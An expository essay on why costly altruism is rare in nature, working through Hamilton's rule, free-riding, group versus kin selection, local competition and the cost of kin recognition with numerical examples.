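# Why costly cooperation is rare in nature: the energy and exploitation costs of altruism

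## What biologists mean by altruism and what it can cost

In evolutionary biology, altruism is behaviour that lowers an individual's own lifetime reproduction and raises another's. The textbook example is worker ants that never breed and spend their lives tending the queen's brood. Foster (2008), in *Altruism*, describes a stranger example, the slime mould *Dictyostelium discoideum*, whose cells gather by the thousand into a stalked fruiting body. Many of the cells die building the stalk, which lifts the rest off the ground to disperse as spores.

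Natural selection tends to eliminate traits that reduce the number of offspring their bearers leave, but biologists have known for decades that such traits can persist under some conditions. It is harder to explain why altruism is not more common. One possible answer is that helpers bear several costs. They use resources both to give help and to maintain the bodily equipment that produces and directs it, and part of the benefit then goes to individuals that do not help. Whether this answer is right depends a good deal on the definitions of altruism, cost and "rare", which biologists have not always used in the same way.

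### Fitness and the four kinds of social behaviour

Biologists count gains and losses in fitness, an individual's expected lifetime contribution of offspring to the next generation. Fitness is an expected number, so a healthy animal killed by a rockfall before breeding had fitness above zero even though it left no young. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Fitness* explains that if fitness meant offspring actually produced, the statement that fitter organisms leave more offspring would be true by definition. Expected number is a simplification because it ignores variation between generations. A lineage in which every individual has two offspring grows fourfold in two generations, while one that alternates between one and three has the same average but grows only threefold. The average is usually adequate for comparing helpers with non-helpers.

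West, Griffin and Gardner (2007), in *Social semantics*, set two further conditions for calling an act altruistic. They count its effects over the actor's whole life, so a sacrifice that the actor later recoups is not altruistic. The act must also leave the actor with fewer offspring than if it had not acted; having fewer than its neighbours is not enough. Motive is irrelevant, so a bacterium can be altruistic.

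The British biologist W. D. Hamilton sorted social acts into four kinds by their effects on the fitness of the actor and the recipient.

| | Recipient gains | Recipient loses |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor gains** | Mutual benefit: wolves bring down a bison together | Selfishness: a cleaner fish bites the fish it is cleaning |
| **Actor loses** | Altruism: a sterile worker raises the queen's young | Spite: a bacterium bursts and poisons its rivals |

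In his original papers, Hamilton did not name the case in which both sides gain. West and colleagues proposed "mutual benefit" because "cooperation" and "mutualism" already had other meanings.

*Game theory in biology* (Leimar and McNamara, 2023) gives the example of cleaner fish, which eat parasites off larger "client" fish. This benefits both fish, but cleaners prefer to eat the client's skin mucus, and a bitten client may swim off or chase the cleaner. The interaction between the same two fish therefore shifts between mutual benefit and selfishness from one bite to the next.

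Spite is harder to identify because each of the four labels describes how an act affects the actor and one particular recipient, and an act can have several recipients. Li and Yang (2026), in *Socio-evolutionary role of bacterial membrane vesicles in cooperation and competition*, describe bacteria that burst after DNA damage, when virus genes in the chromosome switch on and dissolve the cell wall. The cell dies and releases its contents, including toxins. This is spite towards the rivals that the toxins kill, but it may be altruism towards nearby copies of the dead cell, which now face fewer competitors. West and Griffin (2024), in *Microbial Primer*, list cell death that releases toxins among the ways bacteria cooperate.

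### Cooperation that pays the cooperator

Cooperation is broader than altruism. It includes any behaviour that benefits another individual and evolved at least partly because of that benefit. The actor may well gain too.

Joint hunting can benefit the hunter as well as its packmates. MacNulty, Tallian and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Group Size on the Success of Wolves Hunting Bison*, watched wolves in Yellowstone National Park approach and attack bison, which are large, aggressive and able to kill a wolf. A wolf attacking alone seized an adult bison about one time in a hundred. Each additional wolf raised the odds of a capture by 40%, up to a group of about 11. A wolf that joins such a hunt therefore improves its own chance of a meal it could hardly get alone. With elk, which are easier to catch, a lone wolf succeeds about 14% of the time, success levels off at around four wolves,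 and each wolf puts in less effort in larger groups. The researchers measured captures, not reproduction, and nobody has shown directly that joining a bison hunt raises a wolf's fitness. Still, wolves hold back when their own effort would add little, which suggests that they hunt for their own benefit.

Dangerous help is not necessarily altruistic. *Determinants of hyena participation in risky collective action* describes spotted hyenas mobbing lions, which are much larger and kill many hyenas. Hyenas that joined in were more likely to feed at the disputed carcass afterwards than those that stayed out.

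By-product benefits are not cooperation. West and Griffin give the example of elephant dung. Dung beetles eat it and breed in it, but elephants produce it because they must empty their guts, and the benefit to beetles played no part in its evolution. In microbes, by-product benefits and cooperation can be hard to tell apart. Two strains of bacteria that feed on each other's waste are exchanging by-product benefits. If one strain evolves to release extra waste because a better-fed partner returns more food, that is cooperation, but it is mutual benefit rather than altruism because the strain gets its investment back.

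Reciprocity, help given on condition that help has been received, is the behaviour most persistently confused with altruism. The biologist Robert Trivers introduced it in 1971 as "reciprocal altruism", and the name is still used. But as West and colleagues point out, it isn't altruism when measured over a lifetime, because an animal that helps today and receives more in return next month has gained overall.

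### Why helping loses a single encounter

The help that remains after these exclusions brings no return to the helper. The prisoner's dilemma, a two-player game that biologists borrowed from the social sciences, illustrates the difficulty with such help. Two individuals meet once, and each can either help or not. Helping costs the helper 1 unit of fitness and gives its partner 3. The table shows the change in the actor's fitness.

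| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor helps** | 2 | −1 |
| **Actor does not help** | 3 | 0 |

Two helpers gain 2 each and two non-helpers gain nothing, so both individuals are better off if both help. But if its partner helps, an individual gains 3 by withholding help and only 2 by helping. If its partner does not help, it gains nothing by withholding help and loses 1 by helping. Either way, withholding help leaves it 1 unit better off, because it keeps the unit that helping would have used.

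The animals don't need to reason about these payoffs. Suppose that offspring inherit their parent's behaviour, that pairs form at random, and that a fraction *p* of the population helps. A helper then gains 3*p* − 1 on average, and a non-helper gains 3*p*. Helpers always gain 1 less, so their share of the population shrinks every generation until none remain, and the population's average gain falls from 2 to 0. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* works through the game with other payoffs and reaches the same result. It also notes that helping can spread if helpers meet other helpers often enough.

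The outcome depends on the fact that none of the 3 units goes back to the helper. In nature, the helper often shares in the benefit. Many bacteria, for example, release siderophores, molecules that scavenge iron, and any nearby cell can take up the iron, including the one that made the molecule. Siderophores are a public good, a product that takes resources to make and that neighbours can use without contributing.

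West and colleagues give an example in which the cost is still 1 and the benefit 3, but the two individuals split the benefit equally. Two helpers still gain 2 each. A lone helper receives 1.5 at a cost of 1, for a net gain of 0.5, while its idle partner gains 1.5. The partner does better, but the helper also does better than if it had stayed idle, so helping spreads even among strangers.

Foster generalizes this to a group of *n* unrelated individuals that share a benefit *b*. An individual gains by helping as long as its own share, *b*/*n*, exceeds its cost, *c*. With a benefit of 3 and a cost of 1, a contributor gains in a pair, breaks even in a trio, and loses in any larger group. Producing the same molecule can therefore be mutually beneficial in a small cluster of cells and altruistic in a large one.

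Some theorists, following the biologist David Sloan Wilson, call the helper in the pair a "weak altruist" because it ends up behind its partner. Wilson argues that selection within the pair works against helping, which spreads only because pairs with helpers outproduce pairs without. West and colleagues reply that a gene's spread depends on how its bearers do compared with the whole breeding population, and by that standard the helper is ahead. They reserve "altruism" for behaviour that causes the actor an absolute loss, which usefully separates behaviour that needs a special explanation from behaviour that does not.

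### Three costs, and how to add them up

The argument that altruism is rare because it is expensive distinguishes three costs.

The production cost is the energy, material, time or risk that goes into the help itself, the 1 unit in the game above. It varies widely even within one kind of behaviour. Li and Yang describe bacteria that shed small packets of membrane, which can protect neighbours from antibiotics. When a stressed cell sheds packets to get rid of damaged material, the neighbours' protection is a by-product with almost no production cost. When the cell loads the packets with working enzymes that break down antibiotics, it gives away something it could have used. Packets can also form from the fragments of a burst cell, in which case the production cost is the cell's life.

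The machinery cost is the cost of the organs, enzymes, senses, memory or policing that an individual needs in order to help, or to help selectively. Foster attributes the scarcity of reciprocity outside humans to these requirements, since a reciprocator has to recognise its partners and remember what they did. Policing also creates what he calls a second-order problem, because whoever punishes cheats bears a cost while the rest of the group benefits.

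Exploitation occurs when an altruist's help goes to free-riders, individuals that benefit from others' help while giving less or none. These free-riders then outreproduce the altruist.

Of the three costs, only production and machinery should be subtracted from the helper's fitness, and they add together. Exploitation changes who receives the benefit but adds no further cost. A helper whose partner gives nothing back loses 1, which is the production cost, so subtracting exploitation as well would count the same loss twice.

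Suppose a population has 100 helpers and 100 free-riders, and each helper performs one act that costs it 1 unit and provides 3 units of benefit. The total cost is 100 units and the total benefit is 300. If half the benefit goes to helpers, they average 1.5 − 1 = 0.5 each, while the free-riders average 1.5 and take over. If two-thirds goes to helpers, both groups average 1 and neither gains on the other. Above two-thirds, the helpers increase. The cost is the same in every case, so the outcome depends on who receives the benefit. Hamilton's rule gives the general threshold by weighting the benefit by the recipient's relatedness to the helper.

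If each helper must also spend 0.5 on the equipment for helping, the threshold rises, and three-quarters of the benefit has to reach helpers for them to do as well as free-riders. But some equipment directs more of the benefit to helpers. Suppose the extra 0.5 goes into an ability to recognise other helpers, and the share reaching them climbs from half to 80%. Helpers now average 0.9 and free-riders 0.6, so helpers do better than free-riders, although they did worse without the ability. Adding up the costs of a species' defences against free-riders and of the free-riding that those defences prevent would be a second kind of double counting.

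The energy an animal spends foraging for another's young is a fitness cost only to the extent that it reduces the forager's own offspring, and the size of that reduction differs between lean and plentiful seasons. Altruism is also costly by definition, so its costs explain its rarity only if we can say how large they are, which of the three matters most, and where they should be low enough for altruism to appear.

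### What "rare" could mean

Claims about how common altruism is often conflict because people measure different things. They may count the species in which some individuals behave altruistically, the separate evolutionary origins of the behaviour, or the altruistic acts themselves, or they may estimate the total biomass of altruists. All ants descend from a single ancestor that already had workers, so one origin accounts for a great many species. Costly help goes on all day inside any ant nest, and a few such lineages could weigh a great deal while making up a tiny fraction of all animal species. The argument that altruism is rare because it is costly applies most directly to origins, since the number of species in a group also depends on how fast the group later split and how often its branches died out.

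Whether altruism is rare also depends on what counts as an individual. *Crossing scales, crossing disciplines* describes every multicellular organism as a group of "highly altruistic components". This seems reasonable, since skin cells, for example, work and die while eggs and sperm pass on the genes. By that definition, altruism exists in every animal and plant. The claim that it is rare concerns whole organisms, or free-living cells, that help others of their kind.

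Many biologists call cooperation ubiquitous. *Cooperation and selfishness both occur during molecular evolution* describes aspects of it as "extremely widespread in nature", in fungi, plants and animals, and notes that hardly any species lives independently of all others. Altruism can still be uncommon, because cooperation also includes behavior that benefits the cooperator, as partnerships between species nearly always do.

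A more direct challenge is the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's statement that altruism itself is common throughout the animal kingdom. Its examples are vampire bats that regurgitate blood for hungry companions, birds that help at another pair's nest, vervet monkeys that give alarm calls, and sterile insect workers. Only the insect workers are undisputed cases of altruism. A bat may receive blood in return on a later night, and Foster notes that vertebrate helpers can usually breed later in life, which makes true altruism hard to distinguish from a delayed investment. Settling such cases requires measuring lifetime fitness, which the encyclopedia calls notoriously difficult to estimate. Some of the disagreement about how common altruism is therefore comes from animals whose lifetime fitness nobody has yet measured.

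## Models of free-riding and of the conditions in which altruism spreads

Charles Darwin recognised that altruism was a problem for his theory. In *The Descent of Man* (1871), he observed that a man who would sooner die than betray his companions often left no children to inherit his "noble nature". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he answered that a tribe with many such men would defeat most other tribes. Self-sacrifice could then spread because it helped the tribe, even though it killed some of the men who practised it.

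Many biologists of the mid-twentieth century reasoned in a similar way but less carefully. In *Ronald Fisher and group selection*, Asher (2025) gives an example associated with the zoologist V. C. Wynne-Edwards, the idea that animals breed less in anticipation of a food shortage, for the good of the group. An animal that still bred at the full rate would leave more young than its restrained neighbours, and those young would inherit its lack of restraint. The idea did not explain why such animals had not taken over.

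George Williams and John Maynard Smith pressed this criticism in the 1960s. Williams argued that biologists should not credit a trait to selection among groups when selection among individuals could explain it. Maynard Smith modelled mice that settle in haystacks, breed there and then scatter to found new colonies. *Beyond formal equivalence* (Martins and Nomura, 2026) lists the conditions that altruism seemed to need in early models of this sort: small groups, little migration between them, close relatedness within them, and whole groups that die out or multiply at different rates. The geneticist Ronald Fisher had already written in 1930 that selection of whole groups is much slower than selection of individuals. He later explained that this holds for species because they are far fewer than the individuals in them and last far longer.

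### Subversion from within

Richard Dawkins called the main weakness of these explanations "subversion from within". A group of altruists may do very well, but a free-rider inside it does even better.

Suppose everyone starts with a fitness of 1, and each altruist gives up 1 unit to produce 3 units of benefit, which its whole group shares equally. If a fraction *x* of the group are altruists, every member receives 3*x*. A free-rider's fitness is then 1 + 3*x*, and an altruist's is 3*x*. In a group of 100, an altruist gets back only 0.03 of the 1 unit it gives up, so this is altruism in the strict sense.

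In a group of 99 altruists and one free-rider, the free-rider has a fitness of 3.97 and each altruist has a fitness of 2.97. If offspring behave like their parents and numbers change exactly in proportion to fitness, free-riders outnumber altruists after 15 generations, and fewer than 1% of members are altruists after 19. The group's average fitness falls from almost 3 to about 1. For altruism to last, altruistic groups would have to found new groups before free-riders took over, and in mice, 15 generations leaves little time for that.

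### How altruists can lose in every group and still gain

Now take two groups of 100, one with 80 altruists and the other with 20, and apply the same fitnesses for one generation.

| | First group | Second group | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Altruists at the start** | 80 of 100 | 20 of 100 | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| **Fitness of an altruist** | 2.4 | 0.6 | 2.04 on average |
| **Fitness of a free-rider** | 3.4 | 1.6 | 1.96 on average |
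| **Altruists' offspring** | 192 | 12 | 204 |
| **Free-riders' offspring** | 68 | 128 | 196 |
| **Altruists among the offspring** | 74% | 9% | 51% |

The proportion of altruists falls within each group but rises in the population as a whole. The first group, where most altruists live, produces 260 offspring and the second only 140, so the first group makes up a larger part of the next generation. Free-riders do better than the altruists in their own group, but most free-riders live in the second group, where they receive little help.

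If the two groups keep growing but never mix, the gain soon disappears. The altruists' overall share rises to 53% in the second generation because the first group is still outgrowing the second, but free-riders are spreading within the first group. By the fourth generation the overall share is 43%, and it keeps falling towards zero. If each group's territory can feed only 100 adults, the gain never appears. The first group's extra offspring die, so the two groups remain equal in size and the altruists' overall share drops to 41% in one generation.

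The offspring therefore have to leave, mix and form new groups that differ about as much as the old ones did. Random mixing would not produce groups that different. If 51% of the offspring were altruists, nearly all groups of 100 drawn at random would contain between 40% and 62% altruists, and the altruists' share of the population would fall.

Asher cites an experiment in which the geneticist William Muir scored hens by the egg production of their whole group and bred from the best groups. Annual egg production rose by 160% in six generations. Breeding from the best individual layers can backfire, because some of them lay well by bullying their neighbours out of laying. The experiment is good evidence that selection among groups can be powerful when a breeder forms new groups from the winners each time, but we can infer little from it about how often wild animals regroup in a way that has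 the same effect.

### Hamilton's rule as a demand for assortment

The important quantity in the two-group example is the difference between the share of altruists in an average altruist's group and in an average free-rider's group. Of the 100 altruists, 80 live in a group that is 80% altruists and 20 in a group that is 20% altruists, so an average altruist's group is 68% altruists (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). An average free-rider's group is 32% altruists (0.2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 0.2). The difference, 0.36, measures assortment, the tendency of altruists to interact with other altruists more often than chance predicts.

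W. D. Hamilton's rule follows in a few lines. Let helping cost the helper *c* and bring *b* to those it helps. Write *q*(A) for the share of altruists in an average altruist's company and *q*(F) for the share in an average free-rider's. Starting from the same baseline fitness,

- an altruist has, on average, baseline − *c* + *b* × *q*(A);
- a free-rider has, on average, baseline + *b* × *q*(F).

Altruists outreproduce free-riders when *b* × (*q*(A) − *q*(F)) is greater than *c*. If we call the difference in brackets *r*, this becomes the usual form, *rb* > *c*. In the example, 0.36 × 3 is 1.08, which just exceeds the cost of 1. The margin of 0.08 is also the gap between the average fitnesses in the table, 2.04 and 1.96.

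The rule can also show how fast a gene's frequency changes. *The causal meaning of Hamilton’s rule* derives the rule from the Price equation, a general formula for that change over one generation. With fitness calculated as above, the change equals (*rb* − *c*) times the variance in who carries the gene, divided by average fitness. Here that is 0.08 × 0.25 ÷ 2, or 0.01, which is the rise from 50% to 51%.

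Hamilton called *r* relatedness, and in most species family ties are the main source of assortment. An *r* of 0 means that the recipient is no more likely than a random member of the population to carry the helper's gene, and 1 means that the recipient always carries it. An animal got any given gene from one of its two parents, and that parent had an even chance of passing the same copy to another of its young, so full siblings are related by ½. Half-siblings share only one parent, and there is an even chance that the gene came from that parent, so they are related by ¼. Full cousins are related by ⅛. The geneticist J. B. S. Haldane is said to have joked that he would jump into a river for two brothers or eight cousins, the numbers at which the copies of his genes saved would, on average, equal the copies lost.

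With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, an animal should help a full sibling to reproduce (½ × 3 = 1.5) but not a half-sibling (¼ × 3 = 0.75). The half-sibling would have to gain more than 4.

The rule is easier to satisfy for a bird or wasp that stays at home to help its mother raise more young. The helper gives up offspring, to which it is related by ½, in exchange for extra siblings. Full siblings are as closely related to it as its own offspring would be, so it breaks even with one extra sibling for each offspring given up. With half-siblings, it needs two. In this case, *r* in the rule is relatedness to the sibling divided by relatedness to an offspring. *Early-season helping yields increasing returns to scale at the onset of eusociality* describes strict monogamy as a possible precondition for sterile workers because, when the mother mates with only one male, even a modest advantage of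 living in a group can favour staying.

*Relatedness, Conflict, and the Evolution of Eusociality* explains that selection can favour a gene for sterility only if the gene is conditional. Such a gene causes sterility in the individuals that become workers, while the relatives they help carry the same gene and breed.

Applying the rule correctly means counting each extra offspring only once. Wild and West (2026), in *Inclusive fitness and folk inclusive fitness*, consider a gene that makes its bearer give up *c* offspring so that its full siblings can have *b* more between them. The gene spreads if ½*b* > *c*. The ½*b* can represent either the help a bearer gives or the help it receives, on average, from siblings that also carry the gene. Including both counts the same extra offspring twice and makes altruism appear to spread whenever *b* > *c*.

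Altruism can spread through kin selection even if animals cannot recognise their relatives. If the young stay near where they were born, an animal that helps whoever is close by will mostly help kin. The Stanford Encyclopedia points out that cuckoos exploit this kind of rule in birds that feed whatever is in their nest. Altruists can also assort without being related. If a gene for altruism also made its bearers prefer a particular feeding ground, they would meet there and help each other. Such cases seem much less important in nature than family ties.

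### When neighbours are both relatives and rivals

Staying near home seems an easy way to get assortment, since it needs no special senses or memory. Hamilton suggested that it might explain a good deal of altruism, including in microbes. In 1992 the theorist Peter Taylor found a serious difficulty. Relatives who live close together also compete for the same food and breeding sites, so an animal that saves a sister's life may deprive another sister of a breeding site.

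Kanwal and Gardner (2022) work through a version of Taylor's model in *Population viscosity promotes altruism under density-dependent dispersal*. The population consists of many patches, each with room for *n* breeders. The breeders reproduce asexually and die. Their young help one another to survive, some of them move to other patches, and then *n* of the young in each patch, chosen at random, breed. When fewer young move, neighbours are more closely related, which favours altruism, but more of the competition is between relatives, which works against it. The two effects cancel exactly, so altruism spreads only if the benefit is more than *n* times the cost, whatever fraction of the young stay at home.

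In patches with five breeders, the benefit of altruism must be five times its cost for altruism to spread, whether all the young disperse or only one in five does. If all disperse, two young growing up in the same patch have a one-in-five chance of sharing a mother, and relatedness is 0.2. If one in five disperses, and does so safely, relatedness rises to 0.41, which by itself would lower the required benefit to 2.4 times the cost. But four-fifths of the extra survivors stay, and four-fifths of their competitors were born in the same patch, so 64% of the places they win would otherwise have gone to locals. These losses cancel the gain from higher relatedness.

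Altruism failed for the same reason in the example of two territories that could each feed only 100 adults. Help that keeps more neighbours alive does little to spread the helper's genes if the number of breeding places nearby is fixed and the neighbours stay to compete for them.

Taylor assumed that every individual was equally likely to leave, however crowded its patch. Kanwal and Gardner let the young respond to crowding and found that selection favours leaving crowded patches more often. Every patch then keeps about the same number of young, and the extra survivors from altruistic patches go elsewhere to compete with strangers. By their equations, if each patch has five breeders and half of the young that leave die on the way, about 19% of the young leave, and the benefit needed for altruism to spread falls from 5 times the cost to 2.4 times. In simulations of 50,000 breeders over 20,000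 generations, with 25 combinations of patch size and travel risk, altruism also evolved more easily where animals dispersed less.

Limited dispersal can favour altruism, but only if something reduces local competition. Kanwal and Gardner's mechanism is plausible for animals that can tell when they are crowded, but it may not work for organisms that drift or cannot leave. Wild and West found in simulations that when two cooperators produce a bonus by working together, limited dispersal can even reduce cooperation, because local competition outweighs the increase in relatedness. A field biologist who finds high relatedness in a group therefore also needs to measure local competition to judge whether altruism is favoured there.

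### Benefits that level off

In the models so far, each act of help adds the same benefit, however many others are helping. In reality, the first contribution often does more good than the second. For example, cells that already have most of the iron they can use gain little from more siderophores.

In the earlier pair that splits a benefit equally, a lone helper gives up 1 unit and produces 3. Two helpers would produce 6 if their benefits added up, but they might produce only 4.

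| | Partner helps | Partner does not help |
|---|---|---|
| **Actor helps** | 1 | 0.5 |
| **Actor does not help** | 1.5 | 0 |

An individual does better by helping when its partner is idle, and by being idle when its partner helps. If pairs form at random, the population settles at half helpers and half free-riders. When helpers are rarer than that, they mostly meet idle partners and outreproduce free-riders, but they fall behind once they are common enough to mostly meet each other.

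Free-riders and helpers can therefore coexist indefinitely, but among strangers this helping isn't altruism, because at the balance point an individual neither gains nor loses on average by helping. Among half-siblings, the same game settles at 83% helpers. Most helpers then have a helping partner, and a typical helper would gain 0.375 by ceasing to help. Helping is therefore altruistic in this case, and relatedness sustains it, but altruists never displace the 17% of the population who are free-riders.

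Van Veelen (2025), in *The general version of Hamilton’s rule*, has a formula that covers such cases. It adds a term *d* for the bonus or shortfall when both partners help:

*rb* + [*r* + (1 − *r*)*p*] × *d* > *c*

Here *p* is the proportion of helpers in the population, and the term in square brackets is the chance that a helper's partner also helps. When *d* is zero, the formula reduces to the ordinary rule. When *d* is negative, the left side shrinks as helpers become more common, and selection can stop their spread before the whole population helps.

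When *d* is positive, helpers instead do worst when they are rare. Suppose help costs 1 and is worth 1 to an idle full sibling but 1.8 to one that also helps. The formula then favours helping only when more than a quarter of the population are helpers. A few helpers in a population of free-riders would therefore disappear, even though free-riders could not invade a population of helpers. *Early-season helping* argues that returns increase in this way at the start of insect social life. If that is common, altruism may be rare partly because it is difficult to start, even in species where it would persist once established.

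### The dispute over how general the rule is

In 2010 the mathematical biologists Martin Nowak and Corina Tarnita and the entomologist E. O. Wilson attacked Hamilton's theory in *Nature*, writing that his rule "almost never holds". The article carried more weight because Wilson had once been among the theory's leading supporters. *Evaluating inclusive fitness* (Woodford, 2019) recounts the response, which included a reply signed by 137 biologists who described the theory as being as general as natural selection.

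The two sides defined *b* and *c* differently. The critics fixed them in advance as the effects of a particular act, and showed that the rule could then give the wrong answer when effects did not simply add up. The defenders obtained them by regression, fitting the straight line that best relates individuals' offspring numbers to their own genes and their partners'. With these regression definitions, the rule always gives the right direction of change.

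The game with levelling-off benefits shows the drawback of this generality. Strangers have an *r* of zero, so the rule requires only that helping have no cost. The regression gives helping an average gain of 0.4 when 10% of the population help, but an average cost of 0.4 when 90% do. The rule is correct in both cases, but the behaviour is the same, and a biologist who applied the first figure to the second population would wrongly predict that helping would spread there.

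Van Veelen argues that being correct in every case is therefore little reason to prefer a rule. An even simpler rule, that a gene spreads if its bearers have more offspring than others, is also always correct. In the two-group example altruists average 0.08 more than free-riders, so this rule correctly predicts their increase. But it leaves out that each altruist loses 1 unit by helping and makes up the loss by being grouped with other altruists more often than free-riders are. He proposes choosing the version of Hamilton's rule whose costs and benefits stay constant as the population changes. This is the simple version when effects add up, and a version with extra terms when they do not.

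This seems right to me as far as it goes, but 

it does not turn the rule into a forecast. Allen (2025), in *Embracing the complexity of cooperation*, notes that anyone fitting the regression must already know how many offspring each individual had, and so already knows whether the gene increased. That holds for van Veelen's version as well as the older one. What the extra terms offer is a better description. If offspring number peaks at a middling amount of help and then declines, a straight line through the data may show almost no benefit, while a curve would reveal the peak. The idea has a history, too: the biologist David Queller had added an interaction term to the rule in 1985, and the journal's assessment of van Veelen's paper called it "not entirely new", though valuable and convincing.

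In a separate exchange, Nowak and Allen (2015) argued in *Inclusive Fitness Theorizing Invokes Phenomena That Are Not Relevant* that Hamilton's approach was of limited value for explaining insects with sterile workers. Queller, Rong and Liao (2015) replied in *Some Agreement on Kin Selection and Eusociality?* that the disagreement had become quite small. As they read it, Nowak's side now accepted that relatedness matters and claimed only that, where relatedness is high and constant, other factors decide which species evolve workers. Hamilton's rule implies the same, since only *b* and *c* can make the difference when *r* is fixed.

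More recently, Lutz Fromhage and his colleagues argued that Hamilton's accounting fails for termites. A termite queen cannot reproduce without workers, so if we credit all her offspring to the workers' help, she appears to have no fitness, and no termite should become a queen. Wild and West answer that we should instead compare what would happen if a queen and a worker changed places. If the queen has *f* offspring and the two are related by *r*, she would lose *f* and gain only *rf*. When *r* is ½, breeding is worth twice as much as helping one breeder, so Hamilton's theory does predict that some termites will become queens.

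Their defence still assumes, as many of these models do, that each gene has only a small effect on fitness. *Early-season helping* questions this assumption for insects in the early stages of social life, whose effective populations can be as small as 100. Chance can easily eliminate a gene with a small advantage from a population that size, so the genes that matter may be those with large effects.

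### Group selection and kin selection

The two-group example can be analyzed in terms of groups or with Hamilton's rule. Both accounts give the same rise of one percentage point, but they divide it into different components.

| | Gain | Loss | Net change |
|---|---|---|---|
| **By groups** | +9 points, because the first group outgrows the second | −8 points, because free-riders win within each group | +1 point |
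| **By Hamilton's rule** | +13.5 points from help received through assortment | −12.5 points from the cost of helping | +1 point |

Since the 1970s many theorists have concluded from results like this that group selection and kin selection are two names for the same process. David Sloan Wilson, who did much to revive group selection, accepts the equivalence in many cases, and so do many of his opponents. Wilson's *Master Class*, a conversation with the philosopher Jonathan Birch, describes how the two camps draw opposite conclusions from it. The biologist Andy Gardner, for instance, prefers kin selection because its mathematics works better for populations divided into classes such as queens and workers.

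The equivalence concerns group selection in which, as in the example, groups affect how many offspring individuals have, and we count the individuals. In another kind, we count the groups themselves, which split, found new groups or die out. *Five Rules for the Evolution of Cooperation* (Nowak, 2006) describes a model that combines the two. Individuals reproduce within their group, and a group that reaches a maximum size may split. If it does, another group dies out to make room. Groups of cooperators grow faster and split more often. When selection is weak and splits are rare, cooperation spreads if *b*/*c* exceeds 1 + *n*/*m*, where *n* is the maximum group size and *m* the number of groups. With ten groups, the benefit must be more than twice the cost if the maximum size is ten, and more than eleven times the cost if it is a hundred. This agrees with the critics of the 1960s, who thought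 that group selection needed small groups.

Martins and Nomura reviewed 94 studies that model group selection, looking for views on whether it is equivalent to inclusive fitness. Of the 68 studies that discussed the equivalence, 12 accepted it without reservation, 53 accepted it with qualifications, most often that it depends on the case, and 3 rejected it. One person classified all the studies, and the search favoured papers about models, so the exact proportions deserve little weight. Still, outright rejection is clearly a minority position among modellers. Van Veelen, one of the dissenters, denied in *The group selection–inclusive fitness equivalence claim* (2020) that all group selection is kin selection.

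*Are kin and group selection rivals or friends?* points out that showing two statistical formulas to be equal does not show what is happening among the animals. Suppose one group outgrows another only because more of its members have genes for resisting a disease. A calculation by groups would show a large difference between them, although no animal helped another and the groups did nothing as groups. Finding out whether help caused the difference requires studying the animals.

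### What the dispute changes for the argument about rarity

The dispute does little to weaken the argument that free-riders keep altruism rare. Whichever accounting theorists use, strict altruism spreads only if altruists receive more than a random share of the help. Neither side has found a way for it to spread among strangers who meet at random and give nothing back.

But the models undermine some simple versions of the argument. Finding free-riders in a population does not show that altruism is disappearing, since the two can coexist indefinitely when the benefits of help level off as help increases. A cost measured in one population may not apply to another in which more individuals help. And a species may lack altruism because its breeding sites are crowded, or because altruism has difficulty getting started, rather than because each act of help has an unusually high cost.

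Even a small extra cost can decide whether altruism spreads. In the two-group example, altruists gain 1.08 through assortment and lose 1 by helping. If helping also required equipment that added 0.1 to that loss, they would lose more than they gained and would decline, even with the same groups and free-riders.

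## Models of the cost of helping selectively

Altruists usually need some mechanism for helping selectively, because a gene that made all its carriers altruists would often die out. The geneticist Brian Charlesworth pointed this out in 1978. Suppose a young bird can save four younger siblings by dying for them. For full siblings, *rb* is 2 and the cost is 1, so Hamilton's rule seems to favour the sacrifice. But if the gene makes every carrier act this way, the rescued siblings that carry it will die for others in turn. No carrier ever breeds, so the gene disappears however many siblings each death saves.

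Counting every rescued sibling as a future parent misapplies Hamilton's rule. If a gene makes every carrier die for its siblings before breeding, only siblings without the gene become parents, so the whole benefit goes to non-carriers. If the gene acts only in the eldest of each family, one copy dies with the eldest, but on average two copies survive in younger siblings that go on to breed. Altruism this costly therefore requires that the gene be expressed in only some carriers, as with worker sterility.

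A switch that controls a gene for helping can require few resources. The gene might act in a random fraction of its carriers, which requires no senses but misses many of the best opportunities to help. Dawkins (1979), in *Twelve Misunderstandings of Kin Selection*, prefers a switch based on age. A bird that has just left the nest can feed the nestlings still in it, but they are too small to feed the older bird. Parents already have a rule for feeding whatever squawks in their nest, so a gene that delayed a young bird's departure until the next brood hatched might be enough to make it a helper.

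Dawkins also imagines a lion with bad teeth. It chews slowly, which leaves more of the carcass for the rest of the pride, so a gene for bad teeth is in that sense a gene for altruism, even though it requires no machinery for helping. These examples are hypothetical, but they reveal a weakness in the argument that altruism is rare because its machinery takes a lot of resources. The only relevant resources are those needed to add to the equipment a species already has for other purposes.

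### When a fixed cost pays for itself

If a species needs extra machinery to help selectively, the benefit depends on how often it uses that machinery. For example, if helping costs 1 and gives a full sibling 3, each act gains the helper's genes ½ × 3 − 1, or 0.5. If the machinery costs 2 over a lifetime, the first four acts only offset that cost, and the helper comes out ahead from the fifth.

| Benefit of each act | Gain per act (*r* = ½, *c* = 1) | Acts needed to recover a machinery cost of 2 |
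|---|---|---|
| 2.2 | 0.1 | 20 |
| 3 | 0.5 | 4 |
| 6 | 2 | 1 |

Hamilton's rule holds for each act in all three rows, but in the first row, an animal that helps ten times in its life would still lose by having the machinery. Animals that never get a chance to help also bear the cost. If half the animals die before an occasion arises, the others must average more than eight acts each in the middle row for selection to favor the machinery. We should therefore expect costly machinery mainly in species that help often, or whose rare acts of help bring large benefits.

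### Recognising relatives

An animal that helps all its neighbours needs no mechanism for recognising relatives, but it can lose inclusive fitness if only some of them are related to it. Suppose half are full siblings and half are strangers, and each act of help costs the helper 1 unit of fitness and gives the recipient 3. Average relatedness is ¼, so helping everyone loses an average of 0.25 units of inclusive fitness per act. An animal that could recognise its siblings would gain 0.5 units each time it helped one.

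Mistakes reduce this gain. Helping a stranger loses 1, twice the 0.5 forgone by refusing a sibling. If only one neighbour in ten is a sibling, an animal that mistakes one stranger in 18 for a sibling loses everything it gains from recognition, even before counting the cost of the recognition machinery. Recognition must therefore be most accurate where relatives are scarce, and there an animal also has the fewest chances to recover that cost.

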